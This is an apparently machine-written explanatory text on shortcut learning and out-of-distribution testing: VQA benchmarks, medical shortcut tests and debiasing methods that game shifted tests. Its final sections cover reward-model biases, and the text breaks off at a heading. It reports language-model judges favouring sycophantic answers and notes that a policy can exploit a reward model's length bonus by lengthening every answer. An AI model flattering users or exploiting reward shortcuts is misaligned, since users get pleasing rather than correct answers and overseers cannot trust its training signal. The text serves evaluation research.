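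The questions are not independent, because the head questions share 365 pictures and the tail questions share 330. If LXMERT misreads a dark picture, it may get every question about that picture wrong. A standard correction multiplies the variance of each score by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of questions per picture and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two questions about the same picture. The value of $m$ is about 4.7 for the head and 3.2 for the tail. Nobody has reported $\rho$, but a value of 0.1 would widen the interval to plus or minus 4.3 points, and a value of 0.3 would widen it to plus or minus 5.2.

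This slightly overcorrects. The whole test set has only 388 pictures, so at least 307 appear in both parts, and a difficult picture can lower both scores together. The tester can account for both effects by repeatedly sampling pictures at random, with all their questions, and recalculating the gap each time.

Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, not for differences between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues showed that these differences can be large on shifted data. UpDown's head and tail scores each varied by about one point between runs.

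This uncertainty is too large to rank models by their gaps on GQA-OOD's test set. UpDown's gap is 7.0 points and LXMERT's is 7.9, a difference far too small to interpret. The validation set is larger, with 33,882 head and 17,163 tail questions, so the simple interval would shrink to about plus or minus 0.9 points at the same accuracies. But if developers have tuned a model on those questions, its scores on them aren't a clean test.

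### Varying how strongly a model encodes the cue

In the fridge example, the prior is assumed to carry no information about the particular fridge. In medicine, a cue can be evidence. Older people get many diseases more often, so a model that uses a patient's age may be doing what a doctor would do. Removing age from the data would not show whether the model was using it legitimately or as a shortcut.

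Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, deal with this by training a whole family of models that encode age to different degrees. Their main task was to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The method has four steps:

1. They add a second output to the network, which predicts the patient's age from the same internal features that the network uses for the diagnosis.
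2. They scale the training signal from this output. A positive scale makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one removes such information. With 25 scales and five random seeds, they get 125 models.
3. They freeze each model's features and train a simple predictor of age on them. The smaller its average error in years, the more strongly the model encodes age.
4. They measure how much the model's error rates change with the patient's age, and test whether this unfairness goes together with the encoding of age across the 125 models.

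If the network uses age as a shortcut, models that encode age more strongly should be less fair. If it encodes age without using it, changing the strength of the encoding should have no systematic effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues test this with the Spearman rank correlation, which ranges from $-1$ to 1 and depends only on how the models rank. A larger error in predicting age means weaker encoding, so a shortcut appears as a negative correlation between that error and unfairness.

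In the original data, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than those without it, and the correlation was $-0.224$. When the researchers dropped selected patients to widen the difference to 11.2 years, the correlation strengthened to $-0.668$. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was 0.116 and no longer significant. The widened and balanced datasets therefore serve as positive and negative controls, and the method gave the expected result on both.

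The experiment also shows that finding a cue inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Among models that could predict age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had almost the same error rates at all ages. The performance of those trained on biased data changed by an average of 47% per decade of life. This result matters for many systems because, as *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, notes, simple probes can often recover sensitive attributes from a model's features.

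Whether the method treats a sensible prior as a shortcut depends on the definition of a shortcut. Brown and colleagues count an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and they leave the user to decide what "considerably" means. In the original effusion data, weaker encoding of age made the models slightly fairer but less accurate overall, so another user could conclude that the models were using age properly.

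Brown and colleagues applied the same method to a model that recognises skin conditions. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied greatly with age. Yet the correlation between encoding and unfairness was $-0.177$, with a p-value of 0.0746, and they conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause. The other causes they suggest are much like the alternatives to a shortcut in VQA. Acne may look different in older patients, there may be too few examples, or the labels and pictures may be worse.

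This negative result is weaker than it sounds. The correlation of $-0.177$ for acne is statistically indistinguishable from the $-0.224$ that they accept as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, given around a hundred models for each condition. The acne case does show that a strong cue in the data, a model that encodes it and a large difference in performance are together not enough to prove a shortcut.

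The method requires training over a hundred models and having a label for the cue for every patient. It can also give misleading results if the scaling doesn't change the encoding over a wide range, or if some age groups are too small to measure fairness reliably. It tests whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

### Accuracy on the line

Two models can also have different gaps simply because one is better than the other. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test, which here means any test from a different source. For many pairs of tests, the models fell almost exactly on a line, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*.

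The line is straight only after the *probit* transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On this scale, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation for CIFAR-10.2 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the same line.

Miller and colleagues derive such a line in a simple case, where each class is a round Gaussian cloud and the shift moves or widens the clouds in a direction unrelated to the model. The accuracies then approximately satisfy

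$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = k\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}),$$

where $k$ depends only on the shift. With $k = 0.7$, a model that scores 60% on the ordinary test scores 57% on the shifted one, a gap of 3 points. A model with 80% drops to 72%, a gap of 8, and one with 99% drops to 95%, a gap of 4. The gap first grows and then shrinks as the models get better, although the shift affects all of them in the same way. A fairer comparison is a model's distance from the line that other models follow, which researchers call *effective robustness*.

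Of the five models that Kervadec and colleagues tested on GQA-OOD with ordinary images, LXMERT has the largest gap in percentage points between the head and the tail, but it also has the highest accuracy on both. UpDown's smaller gap is therefore no reason to prefer it to LXMERT.

Developers can't always skip shifted tests and choose the model with the best ordinary score, because some results don't follow the line closely. In Camelyon17, a model has to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital it has not seen, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The line also explained only 44% of the variation when the researchers added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, but 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. One way of dividing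 the pictures in a wildlife dataset also gave a less regular pattern.

### When better scores mean worse rules

The relationship can even reverse. In the fridge example, when vision is 80% accurate, the model that always answers "white" scores 10 points higher than the model that follows the image on the ordinary test, but 70 points lower on the reversed one. A developer who chose by accuracy on the ordinary test would pick the worse model for kitchens where most fridges are black.

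Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten networks and measured both accuracies after one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy did worse at the new hospital, although the ordinary scores differed very little. The pattern became much clearer when they trained 24 last layers at once and penalised the layers for relying on the same features.

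They also explain why earlier studies missed the reversal. It disappeared when they kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. Other studies had compared many architectures, but these tend to learn similar rules, so much of the range of possible models went untested.

Four of five further datasets showed the reversal to some extent, including Waterbirds, where the background is a spurious cue for the type of bird. Teney and colleagues think the severity of the shift matters. Mild shifts give a rising line, and a reversal becomes possible when a cue that helps in one dataset misleads in the other. Tests such as VQA-CP create this situation on purpose, so ordinary accuracy is least likely to predict their results.

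Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data negative. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data under these conditions. A developer who finds that the best ordinary model does worst on a shifted test should therefore check the data for noise before blaming a single strong shortcut.

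Training that improves a model's accuracy on shifted examples can also lower its accuracy on others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures of ordinary questions and questions with spurious cues. As the share of questions with spurious cues rose, both models did better on held-out questions of that kind and worse on questions without such cues. The researchers suspect that the models may have learned new shortcuts. If so, a smaller gap would reflect a different dependence on the data rather than better use of the picture.

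### Predicting the drop before it appears

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels, for example from its confidence or from how often several models agree. These methods do badly when a model relies on a shortcut, which is when an estimate would be most valuable. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail on datasets whose subgroups differ in a strong spurious correlation. On a dataset divided by ordinary categories instead, the average rank correlation between predicted and real performance was 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the category. A model that relies on a shortcut may stay confident on examples where the shortcut fails, such as those in HANS, which BERT consistently got wrong.

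Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, asks whether a gap can be predicted during training, before it appears. He trained small convolutional networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a coloured pixel in the corner that always revealed the class. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together before a lasting gap opened.

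The predictor is a logistic regression that is not given any pictures without the pixel. It uses nine measurements from the last 100 training steps, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the network's confidence, to predict whether a lasting gap of more than 5 points will begin within the next 200 steps. On held-out runs with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a predictor given only the training step. In runs where no gap appeared, it raised a false alarm at 3% of the steps tested. When it used only the current measurements, the false alarm rate rose to at least 75%.

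The warning signs partly depended on the network's architecture. The predictor's accuracy dropped to 58% when Monin applied it, without retraining, to a different kind of network. A version that used only the confidence and entropy of the network's answers reached 65%.

These results come from tiny networks and a cue that was always right during training, unlike the language prior in VQA. Monin also used pictures without the pixel to decide when a gap had begun and to select suitable runs, so a developer would need a shifted test to build the predictor. He knew what caused the gap because he had planted the pixel and checked that the networks could learn the digits without it. If the cue were unknown, a developer would have to consider the same rival explanations for an early warning as for the gap itself.

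## How a shifted test is gamed or misses the shortcut

Once researchers have a shifted test, they try to train models that do better on it. A *debiasing method* changes training so that a model relies less on a known spurious cue. VQA-CP became the standard benchmark for these methods, and by 2020 published methods had raised accuracy on it from about 39% to more than 50%, but much of that gain did not come from better use of the images.

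### Letting a second model absorb the prior

One common design pairs the VQA model, here called the base model, with a bias model that answers without the image. Training adjusts the base model to reduce the error of their combined answer, and testers then evaluate the base model alone. Two well-known methods from 2019 work this way. RUBi trains a question-only network as the bias model, and Learned-Mixin, as Kervadec and colleagues describe it, uses the frequency of each answer for the question type. Learned-Mixin combines the two models by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling:

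$$p(a) \propto p_{\text{base}}(a \mid Q, V)\; p_{\text{bias}}(a \mid Q)^{\,g}.$$

The exponent $g$ controls the influence of the bias model, and the base model sets it separately for each example. If $g$ fell to zero, the base model would learn the prior as usual, so the original method adds a penalty to discourage this.

Suppose 90% of fridges are white and the rest are black, the bias model reflects this, $g$ is 1 and the base model starts at 50/50. The combined model then gives "white" a probability of 0.9. Each example pushes the base model towards the right answer by one minus the probability the combined model gave that answer, so a white fridge pushes it towards "white" by 0.1 and a black fridge pushes it towards "black" by 0.9. White fridges are nine times as common, so the pushes cancel out and training doesn't move the base model towards the prior.

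However, the method doesn't strengthen the push to use the image. That push averages 0.18, the same as in ordinary training once a model has learned the prior. The base model may therefore lose the prior without getting better at recognising black fridges.

Some loss of in-distribution accuracy is expected, because the prior helps on ordinary data when vision is unreliable. But if a model does much better on the shifted test than on the in-distribution one, it has probably learned to favour answers that were rare in training.

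### Three faults in the work on VQA-CP

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* identifies three faults in how researchers used VQA-CP. Its subtitle calls the case an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

First, methods exploit the knowledge that the split was made so that common answers to a question type in training tend to be rare in the test. Some use the question-type labels that defined the split. Others only weaken the link between question and answer, but many of these would also fail or need considerable changes if the bias came from another source, such as the images.

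The second fault is tuning on the test set, which VQA-CP encouraged by not including a validation set. This is worse than the same mistake on an ordinary test, because the best settings for shifted data can differ greatly from those for the training data. A developer who tries enough settings may unintentionally find one that inverts the training set's answer frequencies.

The third fault is in how most researchers measured in-distribution accuracy. They first retrained the model on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so a method that inverts the training frequencies does little harm there.

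To show how much these faults matter, the researchers built a rule that uses no image and only the first few words of the question. For each question type $t$, it draws an answer $a$ at random with probability

$$q(a \mid t) \propto \frac{1}{P_{\text{train}}(a \mid t)}.$$

Suppose the training answers to "how many" are "1" in 60% of cases, "2" in 30% and "3" in 10%. The rule then gives "1" about 11% of the time, "2" 22% and "3" 67%. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* discards answers below a frequency threshold to keep very rare ones from dominating, according to its supplement. This leaves "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3" and 1,100 others.

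The rule scored 83.25% on VQA-CP's yes/no questions, compared with 72.78% for the best published method in the comparison, and 49.30% on its number questions, compared with 31.12%. On the remaining questions it scored 0.02%, because a random draw from so many possible answers is almost never right.

The researchers also held out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions as an in-distribution test. Drawing answers at their training frequencies gave 70.10% accuracy on yes/no questions and 32.79% on number questions, and inverting the frequencies lowered these to 55.36% and 11.12%. The usual check is to retrain and test on VQA v2, and it would have missed nearly all of this drop, because with frequencies recomputed on that dataset the losses were only about 1.4 points each.

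Another deliberately useless method trains UpDown normally but then blocks its highest-scoring answer. This raised its yes/no accuracy on VQA-CP from 42.98% to 82.44%, but its overall accuracy on the held-out questions fell from 64.73% to 30.90%.

### The cost of a higher test score

A third method, the *random-image regulariser*, is closer to published methods. It trains UpDown on the normal examples, plus a copy of each question paired with an image from another question. For each copy, it adds the probability the model gives the original answer to the loss, weighted by $\lambda$, so training pushes that probability down.

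The added loss is meant to stop the model from guessing the answer when the image doesn't support it. But in the fridge example, the average added loss on unrelated images is 0.9 for a model that always says "white", 0.5 for an undecided model, and 0.1 for one that always says "black". The model can therefore lower its loss further by inverting the prior than by ignoring it. This would do little harm if the model could always recognise an unrelated image, but it may also start to favour "black" when a relevant image is unclear.

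The table compares UpDown with and without the regulariser at $\lambda = 12$, the setting with the best overall test score. Both versions were trained on VQA-CP, and the figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Answers | In-distribution, without | In-distribution, with | Shifted, without | Shifted, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.73 | 54.24 | 38.82 | 55.37 |
| Yes/no | 79.45 | 64.22 | 42.98 | 83.89 |
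| Number | 49.59 | 34.40 | 12.18 | 41.60 |
| Other | 55.66 | 50.46 | 43.95 | 44.20 |

The overall test score rises by 16.6 points, but almost none of the gain comes from the "other" questions, where guessing is hardest. On yes/no questions, the regularised model scores nearly 20 points higher on the shifted test than in distribution. Inverting the prior would produce that pattern, but merely removing it shouldn't. Retraining on VQA v2 again hides most of the accuracy loss, since the score there falls only from 59.93% to 57.24%.

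A milder setting gives better evidence of real improvement. With training and testing restricted to "other" questions, $\lambda = 4$ raised accuracy on the shifted test from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. A method that learns from counterfactual examples raised both scores by about 1.4 points over its own base model, which a trade-off between the two tests can't explain. These gains are much smaller than the gains in overall scores.

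Much of the gain from published methods also came from the easily guessed questions. Adding the penalty to Learned-Mixin raised its VQA-CP accuracy from 14.61% to 31.12% on number questions, but only from 45.58% to 46.97% on "other" questions. After retraining on VQA v2, the version with the penalty scored 56.35% and the version without it scored 63.26%.

### Gains that did not transfer

A method that makes a model use images better should also help on other tests of reliance on priors. Kervadec and colleagues tested RUBi and Learned-Mixin on GQA-OOD, and Dancette and colleagues retrained seven methods on VQA v2 and tested them on VQA-CE. The table gives selected results in per cent. LMH is Learned-Mixin with the penalty, and CSS adds automatically generated counterfactual examples to the training data. RandImg is the random-image regulariser, and LfF ("learning from failure") is a more general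 method that was not designed for VQA-CP.

| | VQA-CP | GQA-OOD tail | VQA-CE counterexamples | VQA-CE easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown (base) | 39.74 | 42.1 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 35.7 | 32.25 | 75.03 |
| Learned-Mixin (LMH except on GQA-OOD) | 52.05 | 32.2 | 34.26 | 73.12 |
| LMH+CSS | 58.95 | – | 34.36 | 62.08 |
| RandImg | 55.37 | – | 34.41 | 76.21 |
| LfF | 39.49 | – | 34.27 | 76.60 |

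Learned-Mixin scores about 12 points higher than its base model on VQA-CP but 10 points lower on the GQA-OOD tail. The two results come from slightly different versions, because Kervadec and colleagues left out the penalty on GQA, where it lowered accuracy further. The contrast holds without the penalty, since that version still scored 48.78% on VQA-CP.

The gap between head and tail accuracy would be misleading here. Learned-Mixin's gap is 3.7 points, compared with 7.0 for UpDown, because its accuracy fell even more on frequent answers, to 35.9%, than on rare ones. RUBi also lost accuracy on both, but when Kervadec and colleagues kept its question-only branch at test time, it scored 42.1% on the tail and 49.4% on the head, almost the same as UpDown. They conclude that the methods do stop a model from learning frequent patterns, but that this doesn't necessarily help it with rare answers.

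On VQA-CE, LMH+CSS gains 0.45 points on the counterexamples and loses 14.61 on the easy examples. Dancette and colleagues suspect that most of the methods depend on VQA-CP's inverted answer frequencies, which are absent from VQA v2. A less damning explanation is that most of the rules behind VQA-CE combine words with objects in the image, so a bias model that sees only the question can't represent them. RandImg and LfF gain about as much on the counterexamples and lose far less on the easy examples, although LfF gains nothing on VQA-CP. All these gains are half a point or less, which could be within the variation between training runs.

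A control experiment can also show that a method works for a different reason than its designers believe. Some methods train a VQA model to attend to the image regions that people consider relevant to the question, and they did well on VQA-CP. Kervadec and colleagues report that Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) got results at least as good, both in distribution and on the shifted test, by making the model attend to random regions. The improvement therefore can't be credited to attending to the relevant regions.

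*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* mentions that the gain could come from which training questions have human attention annotations. Only some do, and their answers happen to be distributed more like the test answers, so selecting those questions for extra training could leak information about the test. If so, using random regions for the same questions could help just as much, but the researchers knew of no study that had checked this.

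### Removing one shortcut among several

A shifted test can expose a model's reliance only on the cues it shifts. If a model relies on both the background and a watermark, a test that changes only the background won't reveal its reliance on the watermark. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) also found, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

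Alavi's explanation uses a linear model, in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the score for the right answer according to its strength. Suppose a bird's appearance has strength 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2. When the background is misleading but the watermark is right, the score is $2 - 3 + 2 = 1$, and the model answers correctly. If training removes the model's reliance on the watermark, the score becomes $2 - 3 = -1$, and it answers wrongly.

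In this example the model has lost a second shortcut that happened to compensate for the first, but it relies on the background no more than before. When both cues mislead, the total rises from $-3$ to $-1$, so the worst case improves even as some other cases get worse. Alavi proves that in the linear model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of examples, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

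Alavi tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. The table shows a network's accuracy, in per cent, after training on images edited so that the background, the watermark or both no longer predict the label.

| Cue randomised in training | Only watermark misleads | Only background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
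| Background | 93.5 | – | 93.4 |
| Watermark | – | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

A tester who shifted only the background would see accuracy fall from 91.9% to 86.2% when the watermark was randomised in training, and might conclude that the training had failed, but accuracy on the worst group shows that it had helped. The same effect occurs with JTT (Just Train Twice), a standard debiasing method that gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are spurious cues, JTT closed the accuracy gap for the background but widened the gap for the object to 16.4 points.

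A test can also miss shortcuts when a model has many of them. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with eight planted cues. Randomising one cue rarely changed an answer because the other cues outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers therefore found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, while one that measured changes in the model's output scores found all eight. When Alavi randomised only four of the cues in training, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

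These experiments used planted cues, and the proofs, which Alavi drafted with AI tools and checked numerically, apply only to the linear model. In experiments with four planted cues, 97.6% of the significant changes in deep networks went in the predicted direction. But accuracy fell by 8.5 points on groups where no change was predicted, because the networks recognised the animals poorly and some of the shortcuts had been compensating for that.

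### Correcting a model with few counterexamples

Debiasing methods usually need examples on which the shortcut fails, and these can be scarce in fields such as medicine. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting an already trained image classifier on nine versions of five datasets. Eight of the versions had 800 training and 200 validation images, and each minority group (a class with the unusual value of the cue) had only eight training and two validation images.

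They measured *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies in the four combinations of class and cue. Averaged over the nine versions, it was 64.7% before correction. The methods raised it as follows:

| Method | How it corrects the model | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group | 68.8 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | 71.3 |
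| P-ClArC | Removes the direction in the network's features that represents the cue | 75.2 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 78.9 |
| CFKD | Adds edited images that change the model's answer but not the true class | 84.1 |

CFKD, which Bender had earlier helped to develop, was best on six of the nine versions. But it had an important advantage over the other methods, because a "teacher" checked the true class of each edited image. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but here it was a model trained on balanced data. DFR was at a disadvantage because its balanced training set contained only 32 images in most cases. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much information each method received.

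No method was reliable in every test. On one version of the tumour dataset Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Having only two validation images per minority group also makes it hard to choose the best version of a model. A model that gets 60% of such a group right has a 36% chance of getting both images right and a 16% chance of getting both wrong. Delzer and Bender think this explains why some methods did better with error-prone group labels than with correct ones. They produced the error-prone labels by clustering heatmaps, but for four of the nine versions the clusters were too poor to use. A developer who doesn't already know the cue would probably have even more trouble.

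### Rules of practice

Each rule below guards against one of these failures. The first, third and sixth follow recommendations in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*.

1. Measure in-distribution and shifted accuracy on the same trained model. For VQA-CP, this means holding out some of its training questions, such as the 8,000 above. Retraining on VQA v2 hides the cost of inverting the prior.
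2. Choose settings without looking at the shifted test. Held-out training data or a separate shifted validation set, like the one in GQA-OOD, prevents tuning on the test. If the validation set has only a few counterexamples, collect more before comparing methods.
3. Report "other" questions separately and base conclusions on them. A simple classifier can identify the answer type of more than 99% of questions, so a developer could raise the overall score by using inverted guesses for yes/no and number questions and a real model for the rest.
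4. Include controls that should not work, such as inverted random answers or attention to random regions. If one of them matches the proposed method, the method's explanation for its gain is probably wrong.
5. Test a method on a kind of shift that its designers did not use, and report head and tail accuracy as well as the gap. This exposes methods that exploit one particular split, and methods that narrow the gap by doing worse on everything.
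6. Tune the base model as carefully as the new method and repeat small comparisons with several random seeds. Otherwise better tuning or luck can pass for debiasing. One reviewer of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* asked for a measure of statistical significance in its own main results.
7. Where several cues are known, shift them separately and together, and record changes in the answer probabilities as well as in the answers. This helps to find shortcuts that compensate for one another or hide behind the rest.

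## Applying the test to reward models and safety filters

Researchers developed most of these tests for image models, but the method works for any model trained on labelled examples. Shortcuts do more damage when a model's output controls something else. A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. A *safety filter* determines whether to block a request or comment. Both learn from human labels with strong regularities. For example, people often choose the longer of two answers, and comments that mention certain groups of people are often abusive.

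### Preference pairs and the length-only scorer

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, one of which people preferred. If the reward model gives the preferred answer the score $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so any feature that is more common in preferred answers can lower the loss. The best-known cues are length, formatting such as lists and headings, agreement with the user (*sycophancy*) and a confident tone.

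Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), training adjusts the language model, called the *policy*, so that its answers score higher.

Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 ordinary pairs. A scorer that always prefers the longer answer gets 70% right. The tester then collects 100 pairs in which the longer answer is better only 30 times, and the same scorer gets 30% right. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of two other hypothetical scorers.

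| Scorer | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better | Ordinary pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Content only, 70% reliable | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Content and length | 90 | 50 | 78 | 62 |

If the longer answer is better in a share $p$ of the ordinary pairs and $1-p$ of the reversed pairs, and the values in the first two columns are $a$ and $b$, then the shift gap is $(2p-1)(a-b)$. The gap depends on the tester's choice of $p$ as well as on the scorer, so $a$ and $b$ are more useful than the gap.

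Length is a much weaker cue here than the question was for the colour of a fridge. A scorer that uses only the 70/30 split has a loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, so training can still reduce the loss a lot by using content. But unlike a VQA model, which can't change how many fridges are white, a policy can make every answer longer, so even a small bonus for length can have a large effect once a policy trains on it.

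### Pairs in which the better answer is plainer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates $a$ from $b$, using 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In most of *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the rejected one contains an error.

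GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Each prompt therefore gives nine comparisons between a right and a wrong answer. *Normal* accuracy covers the three comparisons where the styles match, *easy* accuracy the three where the right answer is more elaborate, and *hard* accuracy the three where the wrong answer is more elaborate. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models, in per cent.

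| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork's model had the highest average of all the models tested, but its hard accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. On hard comparisons it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, so a developer who compared only averages would miss that BTRM favours elaborate answers while SOLAR does slightly better when the right answer is the plain one.

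Some of the drop may instead occur because the concise answers show less of the working. GPT-4o made them by summarising the detailed ones, so even a careful judge might find it harder to recognise a correct summary of a proof next to a full but wrong solution. Normal accuracy doesn't control for this, because it never compares a summary with a full answer.

These models are old, but the weakness persists in more recent tests. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. It keeps pairs in which the person preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models scored between 20.3% and 50.7%, averaging 32.8%.

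That average somewhat exaggerates the problem. Each label is a person's vote, and people sometimes vote carelessly. As with the mislabelled fridges, a subset selected for the less common outcome contains a disproportionate share of the mistakes. The test is also one-sided, because a scorer that always picks the shorter answer would get 100%.

This matters for judging the remedy that Liu, Miao and colleagues propose. In its last, linear step, a typical reward model multiplies the network's internal features by a set of weights. Their method finds the direction in the features that varies with a cue, such as length, and reduces the weights along it. It raised the average score on Arena-StyleConflict by 18.0 points, and one model's score rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. A new preference for short answers could produce such a gain as easily as better judgement could. But the researchers limited how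 much each edit could reduce accuracy on ordinary validation pairs, which makes a complete reversal unlikely.

They also report an average gain of 8.3 points on the hard comparisons from *RM-Bench*. However, their scores are not comparable with the original ones. InternLM2-7B, one of the unedited models, scored 45.1% in 2024 and 58.3% in their evaluation, so the two teams must have selected or averaged the comparisons differently.

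### When a longer answer really is better

Longer answers are often better. For example, a paragraph on how to treat a burn is more useful than three words. A reward model that favours longer answers may therefore just be favouring better ones. If so, a test made up of pairs in which the shorter answer is better would penalise the model for failing on unusual cases, even though its rule is sound.

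A reward model's preference for longer answers is a shortcut if it remains when the extra words add nothing that people value, or if it outweighs an error. Testers can check this with *matched pairs*, two versions of one answer that differ in the cue, here length, and as little else as possible. If the model scores the longer version higher, that preference is reasonable when people share it, but length is acting as a spurious cue when people are indifferent or prefer the shorter version.

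*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made such pairs for five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one cue, for example by padding it with redundant phrases. Because rewriting can leave its own traces, the model then rewrote the result back to a plain version, and the paper compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and their majority vote decided the result.

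The study covered four reward models and three general language models used as judges. On average, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models' choices conflicted with people's most often for vagueness and jargon, in more than half of the pairs.

List formatting gave a very different result. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people chose lists about as often, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. The strong preference for lists on these questions was therefore mostly not a shortcut, though a tester who looked only at the 89.5% would have mistaken it for the worst bias of all.

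The disagreement rate can also mislead, because a model can disagree with people for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. Reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of those pairs. This can happen when people are almost evenly divided, so a tester needs both the disagreement rate and the overall rate of sycophantic choices. The language models acting as judges are a clearer case of sycophantic bias, because they chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time and people only about 50%.

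Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs to look for the source of the preferences. When only one answer had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The imbalance for jargon is small, yet the models' preference for it was much stronger than people's.

The researchers then fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the cue. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon but only 3.4 for length, and it rose for list formatting and sycophancy. The reward models had not originally favoured list formatting or sycophancy more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

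People can share a shortcut, so a majority vote isn't always the right standard. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using school mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong whatever people think of its style. For each question, they prepared a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They require a reward model to choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded, but they don't require it to be indifferent to length.

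All five reward models failed this test, though not in the same direction. An older one, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance with answers of ordinary length but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can create the opposite bias. A test containing only pairs in which the shorter answer is better would not have exposed a bias against long answers.

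The same study tested for a bias toward confident tone by putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an answer. Adding the phrase to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, every model usually scored the blunt one higher than the hedged one, although the hedged one was more honest. Removing a single direction from the network's features, found with a linear probe, reduced both biases.

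### Changing the format of a right answer

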